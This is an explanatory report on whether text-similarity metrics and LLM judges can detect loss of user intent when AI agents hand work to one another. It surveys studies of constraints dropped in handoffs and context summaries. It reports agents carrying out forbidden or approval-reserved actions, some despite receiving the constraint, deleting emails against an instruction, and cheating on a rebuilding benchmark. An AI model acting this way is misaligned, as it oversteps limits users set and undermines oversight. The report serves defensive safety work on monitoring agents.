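# Can automatic metrics detect loss of intent between AI agents?

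## Intent, handoffs and the scores used to compare texts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, querying a database or sending an email. For larger jobs, developers often combine several agents. One agent reads the user's request and writes a brief for each of the others, these do their parts, and a last agent merges the results into a final action. A handoff is the message, summary or plan through which one agent passes work to the next. An agent can also hand work to itself when a conversation grows too long for the model and a summary replaces the earlier turns.

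An agent can change the meaning of a user's request when it hands the task to another agent. Developers would therefore like an inexpensive automatic test that compares each handoff with the original request and flags changes in meaning. Many scores for comparing texts already exist, most of them from machine translation research, where they substitute for human graders. It is unclear whether they can detect a change in what the user wanted, because most of them measure overall quality, and a handoff that gets the instruction wrong can still be good in every other respect.

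### What a handoff carries

OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a documentation page for its agent toolkit, describes a handoff as a way for one agent to delegate tasks to another, such as a specialist in refunds. The receiving agent gets the entire conversation history by default, but developers can add a filter to cut it down. Docker's *Handoff Tool* uses the word only for transferring the whole conversation. Docker has a separate tool for delegating a sub-task and collecting the result.

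The risk to the user's wishes is greatest when the receiver sees only another agent's account of the request. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a pipeline in *Signed but Not Safe*. Only one agent, the orchestrator, reads the request. Its handoff goes through a relay to two workers and then to a merger, which makes the final decision. In one condition, the relay is a language model that must compress the handoff to at most 120 words. In another, a script acts as a hostile relay and tampers with one requirement by weakening it to advice, relaxing a threshold, dropping an exception or deleting the requirement.

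Intent is what the requester wants done, including what the agents must leave alone and under which conditions. A constraint is a part of the request that limits the allowed actions, such as a prohibition, a condition, a deadline or a quantity. In experiments, agents lose constraints often enough to justify a check, and a constraint can be lost even when the text still mentions it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, describe a request to send a vendor summary before a deadline. A reviewing agent notes that sending it requires a security approval, which is missing. The handoff still mentions the approval, but only as a formality. The executing agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

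Sun and colleagues distinguish semantic availability, which means the information is still there, from operational preservation, which means it still restricts what the next agent may do. They split a blocking condition into four fields: the stop itself, the unmet prerequisite, who has the authority to resolve it, and a permitted fallback. A score that measures whether two texts are about the same things measures semantic availability at best.

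### One request, retold six ways

Consider a request to an agent that looks after a company's servers:

> Delete the staging backups older than 30 days, but do not touch production without Dana's approval.

Staging is a test copy of a system and production is the live one, so the second half of the sentence protects the system customers depend on. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the stop is "do not touch production", the prerequisite is an approval and the authority is Dana. The request includes no fallback, though the staging work can go ahead.

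| Version | Text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | Remove any staging backup that is more than 30 days old; leave production alone unless Dana has signed off. | None |
| Negation dropped (polarity flip) | Delete the staging backups older than 30 days, but do touch production without Dana's approval. | The prohibition becomes an order |
| Condition omitted | Delete the staging backups, but do not touch production without Dana's approval. | Recent backups go too |
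| Obligation weakened (modal weakening) | Delete the staging backups older than 30 days, but try not to touch production without Dana's approval. | The prohibition becomes advice |
| Number changed | Delete the staging backups older than 3 days, but do not touch production without Dana's approval. | Nearly four more weeks of backups go |
| Approver changed | Delete the staging backups older than 30 days, but do not touch production without Priya's approval. | The wrong person can open production |

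The damaged versions look far more like the original than the faithful one does. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an audit of similarity checks in agent software, argues that this is typical of how people write. To negate a statement, weaken it or change a quantity, a writer adds or swaps a word and keeps the rest, whereas a paraphrase replaces most of the words. Frias measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one. In the audit's test texts, a natural reversal had an index of about 0.72 with its original, and a full faithful rewrite had about 0.06. For the request about Dana, the index is 0.94 for the dropped negation and 0.17 for the paraphrase.

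### Word and character overlap

The oldest family of scores counts shared pieces of text. BLEU, for many years the standard metric in machine translation, cuts both texts into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it takes a precision pₙ: the share of n-grams in the new text (the candidate) that also occur in the text of comparison (the reference). As Zhang, Kishore and colleagues explain in *BERTScore* (2019), each n-gram in the reference can match only once, and a brevity penalty discourages very short candidates. The score is the geometric mean of the precisions times this penalty, BP:

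BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c < r, and 1 otherwise

Here c is the length of the candidate in words and r the length of the reference. The version that lacks "not" has 15 words, all of which occur in the request, as do 13 of its 14 word pairs, 11 of its 13 triples and 9 of its 12 runs of four. The geometric mean is 0.88 and the penalty for being one word short is 0.94, so BLEU is 0.82. The faithful paraphrase has no run of four words in common with the request, so p₄ is zero and BLEU is too. Smoothed variants of BLEU give a small positive number instead. With capitals and punctuation ignored, the six versions score as follows.

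| Version | Jaccard index | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Negation dropped | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Condition omitted | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Obligation weakened | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Number changed | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Approver changed | 0.88 | 0.88 |

BLEU scores only the n-grams in the candidate, so omissions lower the score mainly through the brevity penalty. Every word of the version without the age limit appears in the request, so its word precision is perfect. Its brevity penalty is 0.72, which would be the same for a faithful summary of that length.

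The metric chrF works on characters instead of words and counts in both directions. Its precision P is the share of the candidate's character n-grams that have a counterpart in the reference, and its recall R is the share of the reference's character n-grams that survive in the candidate. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, averages each over n from 1 to 6 and combines them as

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

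with β = 2, which gives recall the greater weight. (The variant chrF++ adds single words and word pairs to the character n-grams.) Recall is the more useful half for a handoff, since it measures how much of the request is still there. But it measures this in characters. Turning 30 days into 3 removes one character out of 84, spaces aside, and chrF stays at about 0.96.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a neural network computes for a text; training arranges the vectors so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, start from a language model that outputs one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word). Their method averages the token vectors into a single vector for the sentence. It does the same for the other sentence and takes the cosine of the angle between the two results, u and v:

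cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Sentence-BERT is fast because it processes each sentence only once. It found the closest pair among 10,000 sentences in about five seconds, compared with about 65 hours for a model that processes two sentences together. But because Sentence-BERT processes the two texts separately, any difference between "do touch" and "do not touch" has to be preserved in an average over each whole sentence.

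To turn the cosine into a decision, a developer fixes a threshold τ. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) writes the rule for a query q and a candidate c, with e as the embedding function, like this:

accept(q, c) = 1 if cos(e(q), e(c)) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

When two texts have to express the same proposition, the rule must reject near-copies in which a modifier has moved to another noun, the subject and object have been swapped, or a negation has been added or moved. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example where a cosine threshold fails to do this. Under SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, a long sentence about grant money that "may be available" has a cosine of 0.96 with the same sentence reading "may very well be available". Negating one of the two raises the cosine to 0.98, so any threshold that accepts the harmless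 pair also accepts the negated one.

BERTScore, the metric of Zhang and colleagues, does without the average. It keeps all the token vectors, computes the cosine between every token xᵢ of the reference x and every token yⱼ of the candidate y, and matches each token with its most similar partner in the other text. Matching from the reference gives recall, and matching from the candidate gives precision. The final score F1 combines them:

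R = (1/|x|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Here |x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens, so each token counts equally. Suppose the request has 16 tokens and the handoff drops "not", whose best remaining match has a cosine of 0.5, while every other token still matches perfectly. Recall is then 15.5/16, or 0.97. This is a simplification, because the model computes each word's vector from its context, so the vectors of neighbouring words would shift too. An optional weighting makes rare words count more by setting a word's weight to −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it. This should make the score more sensitive to the loss of "Dana's" or "30", but less sensitive to the loss of "not", one of the most common words in English.

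Raw BERTScore values fall within a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version. Recall R, for example, becomes (R − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read without changing the ranking of the candidates.

### Learned metrics

For a learned metric, researchers train a model to predict the rating that a human would give. The simplest design to follow is BLEURT, which compares two texts in the same language and is in that respect the closest to a handoff check. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, feed reference and candidate together into the language model BERT, take the vector v that the model outputs for the pair as a whole, and put one linear layer on top:

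q̂ = W × v + b

Here q̂ is the predicted rating. Training adjusts the weights W, the offset b and BERT itself to minimise the average of (q − q̂)² over a few thousand pairs with human ratings q. Before this, the model is trained on about 6.5 million synthetic pairs, which the developers made by altering Wikipedia sentences. They let BERT fill in blanked-out words, translated sentences into another language and back, or deleted words at random. One task in this earlier training is to predict whether the altered sentence follows from the original or contradicts it, so BLEURT has had some exposure to reversals.

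COMET, from Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, adds the source text. A multilingual encoder turns the source, the translation and the human reference translation into sentence vectors s, h and r. The metric joins them into one long vector

(h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h − s|; |h − r|)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and a small network maps the result to a score. The products and differences are there to bring out where the vectors disagree. As in BLEURT, training minimises the squared error against human ratings. There are also versions that need no reference: *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) tests one of each type.

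The more recent *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a much larger model, Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. It replaces the model's text output with a regression head that produces a single number, and trains the model on ratings from the yearly WMT translation competitions. The training data also includes artificial examples of faults that are rare in the real data, such as missing content and fluent translations unrelated to the source. The resulting metric accepts a source with or without a reference.

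The errors such a model learns to penalize depend on how human raters score translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes two protocols used in the 2025 competition. One calculates the score from marked errors, deducting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. In the other, raters mark errors and then set a slider between 0 and 100. Under the first protocol, a reversed instruction marked as one major error loses as many points as five minor errors. That weighting may be reasonable for a translation, but it isn't for an agent that can delete backups.

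### Which text is the reference

In translation, the source is the text in the foreign language, and the reference is a professional's own translation of it, made independently of the machine's. Nobody writes a model answer for a handoff, so the original request, the only trustworthy text, has to serve as both the source the agent worked from and the reference for scoring the result. BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and BLEURT can use it directly. A three-input metric such as COMET would need the request as two of its inputs, which is outside its normal training, so a reference-free version is the more natural choice.

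A more basic difference is that a translation should carry over everything in the source, while a handoff often shouldn't. The agent that cleans up staging may not need to know anything about production if it has no access there. A brief may also add steps and file names that the user never mentioned. Real requests contain chatter and changes of mind, which Chen and colleagues built into their tasks by surrounding the requirements with background sentences and a withdrawn draft that looks like a rule. An agent is right to leave out the withdrawn draft, but doing so lowers its recall against the full request. Low similarity to the request is therefore weak evidence that the handoff damaged the intent, even when the metric measures similarity well.

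### LLM judges and entailment models

An LLM judge is a large language model with instructions to score or compare texts. If x is the request and y the handoff,

score = g(LLM(instructions, x, y))

where g stands for whatever reads the number or verdict out of the model's answer. The judge needs no training on ratings. Among the systems that Lavie and colleagues list, GEMBA-V2 prompts GPT-4.1 mini with neither a reference nor rating data. A judge also differs from the other scores in that the developer chooses the question. "How similar are these texts, from 0 to 100?" invites much the same answer as an embedding would give. "Does the second text allow anything that the first forbids?" goes straight to the matter. The result then depends on the wording of the prompt and on the model behind it, and it may vary from one run to the next.

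Entailment models have the narrower task of predicting whether one text follows from another. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the model outputs three probabilities that sum to 1, for entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction (the hypothesis cannot be true if the premise is) and neutral (neither). Reimers and Gurevych, who used two of the standard training sets to train sentence embeddings, report 570,000 labelled pairs in SNLI and 430,000 in MultiNLI.

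Unlike cosine similarity, entailment has a direction, and a handoff check needs to test both. Suppose the request says "You must not touch production without Dana's approval" and the handoff weakens this to "you should not". The request plausibly entails the handoff, but the handoff does not entail the request, so the weakening shows up only when the handoff is the premise. The omitted age limit shows up only when the request is the premise, because an order to delete all staging backups covers the old ones, but an order to delete old backups does not imply an order to delete them all. A legitimate summary will also fail in one direction, since a short text rarely entails a long one. Commands are neither true nor false, so it is safer to recast them as statements about what the agent must or may do before testing for entailment.

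### Grading a detector

Translation researchers mostly ask whether a metric ranks better translations above worse ones. A safeguard has to decide whether to stop a single handoff, with nothing to rank it against. Suppose a detector examines 100 handoffs, 20 of which are damaged.

| | Damaged (20) | Faithful (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 15 hits | 16 false alarms |
| Detector lets it pass | 5 misses | 64 correct passes |

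The hit rate is 15/20, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 16/80, or 20%. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 15/31, or 48%. Plain accuracy is 79%, slightly below the 80% that a detector would reach by never raising an alarm. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on damaged and faithful texts. A detector that never raises an alarm then scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, while this one scores (75% + 80%)/2, or 0.775.

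Precision also depends on how common the damage is. If only 20 handoffs in 1,000 are damaged and both rates stay the same, the detector catches 15 of them but raises 196 false alarms, and precision drops to 7%. A team that sees thirteen false alarms for every correct one will probably switch the detector off.

All these figures are calculated at a single threshold. To judge the score itself, researchers move the threshold through its whole range, plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. *Receiver operator characteristic analysis primer* (Eng, 2005) explains this area as the probability of picking out the positive case in a random pair of one positive and one negative. For a similarity score, this is the probability that a random faithful text scores higher than a random damaged one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless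 score, 1 for a perfect one, and 0 for one that always ranks the damaged text higher. A high AUROC does not guarantee that any particular threshold works. If every damaged handoff scores above 0.80 and the detector flags only texts that score below 0.60, it catches no damaged handoffs, however well the score ranks the texts.

In the BLEU example above, the faithful paraphrase scores 0, below all five damaged versions, so the AUROC is 0. A second faithful version could stay closer to the original wording: "Delete staging backups that are older than 30 days, but do not touch production without Dana's approval." Its BLEU is 0.73, which is higher than the scores for the omitted condition and the weakened obligation but lower than the other three. Adding it means that two of the ten pairs are ranked correctly, which raises the AUROC to 0.2 with the same metric and damaged texts. The choice of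 faithful examples can therefore change the result substantially. To control for this, Frias gives each original text four kinds of variant, which are either close to it or distant in wording and either keep or reverse its meaning, and then compares faithful with damaged texts only where the word overlap is about equal.

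## What agents lose when they pass work on

In 2026, several research groups measured how much of a request survives when agents hand work over. Some induced losses, for instance by capping a summary at 25 words. Others gave agents ordinary work and observed what disappeared. Induced losses show how a handoff can fail and what happens next, but only observed losses give much indication of how often handoffs fail. In both cases, the researchers checked for particular constraints or facts, using string matching, LLM judges or quiz questions. Their results show what kinds of loss a similarity score would have to detect, but not whether it could detect them.

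### A blocker that no longer blocks

Sun and colleagues induced the loss in an experiment with 1,296 episodes, each concerning a request that runs into a blocking condition, or blocker, such as a missing security approval. In every episode, a reviewing agent with the full record correctly identifies the blocker. A second model call then writes the handoff. A third, the executor, receives the task and the handoff but not the full policy, and picks an action from a fixed list.

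Across six model configurations, Sun and colleagues varied how the second call wrote the handoff. They count a blocker as deactivated if the handoff turns it into a caveat, defers it, omits it, or leaves out a field that matters for action.

| How the model wrote the handoff | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the blocker in full | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it but kept the fields | 27.8% | 0% |
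| Cited a similar past case (precedent substitution) | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan (plan assimilation) | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval to a later agent (ownership deferral) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it several times (multihop compression) | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The rates are high partly because the executor was instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, and because a missing fallback alone counts as deactivation. Results also varied by model. Averaged over all conditions, Qwen3.5-397B deactivated 16% of blockers, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, with its reasoning mode off, deactivated 70%.

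A handoff can mention a missing approval without treating it as a reason to stop, and a repair experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how much this matters. Executors given damaged handoffs chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes. When the researchers restored only the prerequisite, every handoff named what was missing, but the rate was still 73.4%. When they restored only the stop label, the rate fell to zero. A metric that checks whether the approval is still in the text would have passed handoffs that led to forbidden actions.

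In a further test, Sun and colleagues ran the same 64 damaged handoffs through two executors. Restoring all four fields (stop, prerequisite, authority and fallback) raised the share of runs in which the executor recognised the blocker from 6.2% to 99.2%, and cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. They then left the handoffs damaged and prompted the executor to check for authorization before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still deactivated. A developer who looked only at the final action would miss the damage, and the next agent to read one of these handoffs without that prompt would still be working from a damaged handoff.

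These figures come from an instrument that combines string matching with the writing model's judgments of its own handoff. As a check, five other language models judged 240 handoffs without knowing which condition each came from. Their majority agreed with the instrument in 93% of cases on whether the blocker still restricted action, but in only 65% on whether the handoff named the responsible person. No humans rated the handoffs, so these percentages measure only agreement between models.

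### Facts without their limits

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared how well the same handoff preserves the facts the next agent needs and the markers, such as "do not include in the final report", that limit the use of sensitive details. They wrote 36 scenarios containing both, in areas such as scheduling and human resources. An LLM judge gave each fact and marker 1 point if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it omitted it. The average scores show the effect of a hard word limit.

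| Model | Markers, baseline | Markers, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

At 25 words, between 25% and 39% of the markers were missing, depending on the model, but no facts were. Only 1% to 7% of the markers were weakened. In the baseline handoffs of the first two models, marker survival and fact survival were almost uncorrelated, so a score that measures how many facts came through can't be used to estimate how many of the limits on them did. Two of the researchers labelled 100 items without knowing the condition, and the judge agreed with them on 92%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74.

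The team also tested how the wording of a marker affects what the next agent discloses. GPT-5-mini disclosed the sensitive detail in 44 of 48 cases with no marker, 35 with "use discretion", 6 with "please consider not disclosing", and 2 with a plain prohibition. Both softer phrases weaken the prohibition, but only "use discretion" removes most of its effect. A metric would therefore have to distinguish polite instructions from vague ones.

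A handoff can also drop the fact that triggers a rule. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) simulated a bank's money laundering checks on 100 task variants. They compared a single agent, a three-stage pipeline, and an orchestrator that delegates to subagents. Of the facts that had to cross two handoffs, Qwen2.5-32B lost 9 of 16 in the pipeline and 22 of 26 between orchestrator and subagents. The newer gpt-4.1-mini lost 1 of 30 in the pipeline and 1 of 18 between orchestrator and subagents. The single agent lost none, since it makes no handoffs.

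Li and Wang set no length limit, so they did not induce the loss they observed. But their counts are small and their measure is crude. They searched the handoffs for preset strings such as "nationality_mismatch", so a handoff that reported the mismatch in other words may have counted as a loss, and they report no human check. Their more durable finding is that the errors went in both directions. The system failed to escalate a suspicious case when a handoff dropped a risk signal, and it escalated a harmless one when a handoff dropped evidence that the customer merely shared a name with a politically exposed person.

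### Loss in ordinary delegation

The largest test of delegation that doesn't deliberately induce loss is *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In each of its 600 office tasks, agents must do some preparation, but certain actions are reserved for the user's approval. For example, an agent may have to draft a batch of vendor payments while having access to the tool that issues them. Fixed rules detect whether an agent carried out a reserved action, and an LLM judge decides whether the approval requirement was weakened or dropped before it reached the executing agent. On 132 cases labeled by people, the judge agreed with the labels 91% of the time (kappa 0.815) and found 83% of the losses that people had found.

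How often the constraint disappeared depended mostly on the model leading the work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost it in 44.7% of tasks and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano in 1.2%. For Sol, 92% of the losses came at the first handoff, where the lead agent restates the task. But when Sol also did the executing, a team with supervisors carried out a reserved action in only 1.0% of tasks, so testing Sol by its results alone would have shown almost nothing wrong. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the lead and used Nano for the executors, which saves money, the rate rose to 24.9%.

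The same data also show the opposite mismatch. With three levels of supervisors, Qwen3.7 Plus carried out reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, although the judge found the constraint weakened or missing in only 1.3%. Even if the judge missed some losses, most of these agents apparently received the constraint and acted against it, so a check on handoffs, however accurate, would not have stopped them.

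### Summaries that replace the conversation

Context compaction replaces earlier turns with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. Counting deletions would therefore have missed 47 of the 75 summaries that dropped the instruction.

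The same team then planted 15 constraints in histories of about 100,000 tokens and compacted the histories with several methods. The constraints were planted, but any loss came from the compaction itself. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. The best result was 98%, for GPT-5.4-mini on one type of history, but the same model kept only 6.7% on another. A GPT-5.4 judge decided whether each constraint was still there, and the team reports that its verdicts were consistent with those of a second model and a human annotator.

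Some of these histories are artificial, since the chat histories join about 128 conversations end to end. But constraints from real GitHub issues, tested in the coding sessions that resolved those issues, were not retained much more often. No method retained more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints. Stating a constraint late in the conversation or calling it important generally helped, but neither made retention reliable. At 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% on one type of history. Rules about process, such as how to arrive at an answer, were retained least often under every method.

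Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, observed smaller losses in real use. They took 44 sessions between programmers and coding agents, extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and had an LLM judge check whether each one appeared in the next summary. The judge found 19% missing, and a judge from another model family found 24.5% missing. The summaries lost 6.2% of specifications of what to build, 35.9% of instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of instructions on what to leave alone. Part of the gap between these results and the 17% survival rate arises because more than a third of the constraints were specifications, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues' definition excludes.

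Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a rule about how to work, though not correctly. Specifications may also be protected by files, since an agent that forgets which feature it was building can look at the code. An instruction like "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation. In a test where agents had to rebuild an existing program, the prompt contained three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of them and the tenth about two, although the summarization prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

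The benchmark scores barely reflected this. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether it had to compact often or rarely. The lost rules also can't explain why agents cheated, because in these runs the cheating began before the first compaction.

The effect of a dropped prohibition also depends on which model reads the summary. In an example from *The Missing Boundary* (2026), two models received the same damaged summary of a content-moderation task. One asked for approval before suspending any accounts, and the other suspended them.

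### Notes written from notes

When rules disappear over several summaries, the harm could come from summarizing at all or from summarizing summaries. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated these two causes using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent plays eight rounds and remembers everything. In another, eight agents play one round each, and each leaves its successor a note of at most 300 characters. Scores range from 0 to 5.

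Two further arrangements isolate the causes. In one, each new agent receives the complete record of earlier rounds instead of a note. In the other, it receives a 300-character note whose writer could consult the complete record. If M is the score of the single agent, F the score with full records, C the score with notes written from the record and R the score with notes written from notes, then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

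The three terms are the losses from changing agents (M − F), compressing once (F − C) and compressing repeatedly (C − R). On the ten games where OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol lost most, M was 4.24, F 4.29, C 3.47 and R 1.65. Changing agents therefore caused no loss, compressing once caused a loss of 0.82, and compressing repeatedly caused a loss of 1.82, or 70% of the total loss of 2.59. Instructions to revise the old note or to list what was confirmed and what was still open helped little.

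Completion rates understate the loss. Across all the games, gpt-5.6-luna reached the goal in 7% of the later rounds when it worked from notes and in 15% when it remembered everything, a gap of eight percentage points. But measured by score, 48% of what the model gained from experience was lost when it worked from notes. To see what the notes contained, Liu had a language model answer multiple-choice questions about each game's rules using only the note. A second model gave the same answers 91% of the time.

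These agents had to discover the rules, whereas a user's constraint is given at the start, so constraints may be lost at a different rate. A correct statement in one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes was still correct in the next note 89% of the time. If a user's constraint had the same chance of surviving each rewrite, independently of the others, it would survive seven rewrites only 44% of the time.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the deployed coding agents that build each new summary on the last one. Doing so saves time and money. The paper estimates that having Claude Fable 5 condense a history of 800,000 tokens to 100,000 takes about 26 minutes and costs $13, and an agent that worked from the full record would have to do this for every query.

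### Keeping constraints out of the summary

Since the loss happens when a model rewrites the text, one remedy is to copy the constraints word for word. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any constraint into a separate list, and append the list to the summary. More than 90% of the planted constraints then survived. In a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that respected the constraint rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. An automatic check could also use such a list to compare requirements one at a time.

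The list still has to look like instructions. When *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) presented remembered constraints under a heading that called them standing instructions still in force, an assistant satisfied 18 of 19, up from 10 of 19. A generic summary of key points did not help (8 of 20). Even an explicit reminder does not guarantee compliance. In the email experiment, restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

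Xu and colleagues used a separate component, rather than the agents, to enforce the constraint. It derived a list of permissions from the original request and checked every tool call against it. This reduced unauthorized actions for every model and blocked at most 3.5% of the calls required by the task. When the agents instead passed the permissions down the chain, and each could narrow them, this stopped unauthorized actions but also blocked up to 54.5% of the required calls.

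A structured list helps only if its contents are correct. Wang, Goyal and colleagues added a field to each fact naming who was allowed to see it, which they filled in from their own answer key. With these fields, neither of their two main models disclosed anything in 48 cases. When they inverted the permissions, GPT-5-mini disclosed the detail in 44 of 48.

Restoring text might also help simply by making a summary longer. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) tested this on company filings rather than agent messages, by adding some of the omitted facts back to summaries that had changed a model's decision. Adding facts that gave context restored the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of random or boilerplate facts.

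### Which changes a metric would have to catch

A handoff can also add permissions or restrictions that the record does not support. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for these in summaries by two open models. Unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2% and 2.4% of the models' summaries, and unsupported permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. Two AI readers confirmed these cases, but they read only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

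There is less evidence about altered numbers. *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) lists specific values and exceptions to rules among the first things that compression discards, but these are omissions, not alterations. No results from the experiments above show how often an agent accidentally changes "30 days" to "3 days" or drops a "not". Instructions can also be reversed without any word changing into its opposite. In one of the email sessions, a request for suggestions became an order to delete because the summary left out the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional mail and spam.

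The table orders the changes by how often they appeared in these experiments, with examples from the request about Dana and the backups. The order is approximate because the tasks, models and definitions differ, and some rates come from induced losses.

| Change | Example | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of a whole constraint | The brief does not mention production | Observed: 36–37% of rules on how to work or what to leave alone, in real sessions (Salle and colleagues); 83% of planted constraints (Wang, Zhang and colleagues). Induced by a word limit: 25–39% (Wang, Goyal and colleagues) |
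| Omission of a fact that triggers a rule | The brief leaves out that one of the staging machines is really production | Observed: 3–6% with one model, 56–85% with another (Li and Wang) |
| Omission of part of a constraint | "Production needs approval", with no mention of Dana | Induced: approver missing in 22–89% of compressed handoffs (Sun and colleagues) |
| Weakening to advice or a vague caution | "Be careful with production" | Induced by a word limit: 1–7% (Wang, Goyal and colleagues) |
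| Addition of a restriction or permission | "Dana has approved production" | Observed: 0.1–2.4% (Chu) |
| Changed number or dropped "not" | "Older than 3 days"; "do touch production" | No rate reported |

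## How well translation metrics agree with human raters

The experiments on agents checked for particular constraints and facts, not overall similarity. Researchers have tested general similarity and quality scores mainly in machine translation, which has the longest record of such tests. Translation suits them because the source text determines what the translation has to say, so different raters can judge an output against the same standard. Human ratings are also already available, because WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, collects them every year to rank translation systems. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced the 21st round of that competition. A companion task reuses the ratings to test the metrics, which is called meta-evaluation. Developers score the same translations with their metrics without knowing the ratings, and the organisers measure how well the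 scores agree with the ratings.

The texts are news, short stories, social media posts and video transcripts. None are agent messages, so the results carry over to handoffs only by analogy.

### How the yearly task works

For the 2025 task, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 translation systems for each pair. For 14 of the pairs, raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA), which has a slider where 0 means "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". For the other two, they used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which deducts points for each error. A second person also rated the ESA translations, so the organisers could compare one person's ratings with the other's as they would a metric's.

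At system level, the question is which of two translation systems is better on average. The official measure, soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), begins with a significance test. The test randomly swaps the two systems' scores, segment by segment, and counts how often chance alone produces a lead as large as the real one. The result is a p-value near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is, and around 0.5 if the scores cannot separate them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the formula, which averages over all pairs of systems:

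SPA = average of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

Suppose the human ratings give a p-value of 0.02 for two systems. A metric with a p-value of 0.30 for the same pair ranks them in the right order but scores only 0.72, because its evidence for that order is much weaker than the raters'. A metric with a p-value of 0.98 scores 0.04 because it strongly favors the wrong system.

At segment level, the question is which of two translations of the same passage is better:

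accuracy = (pairs in the same order for metric and rater + pairs tied for both) / all pairs

Raters often give two translations the same score, while a metric that outputs numbers like 0.8312 and 0.8309 almost never does. The organisers therefore count metric scores within a certain distance of each other as ties. They set this distance separately for each metric to maximise its accuracy.

### The 2025 results

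LLM judges were best at identifying the better system. On single segments, the older metrics based on overlap and embeddings did better than the LLM judges when a human reference translation existed. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

| Metric | How it works | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
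| TASER-Ref | LLM judge (OpenAI's o3) with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Embeddings of single words, rare words count more | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
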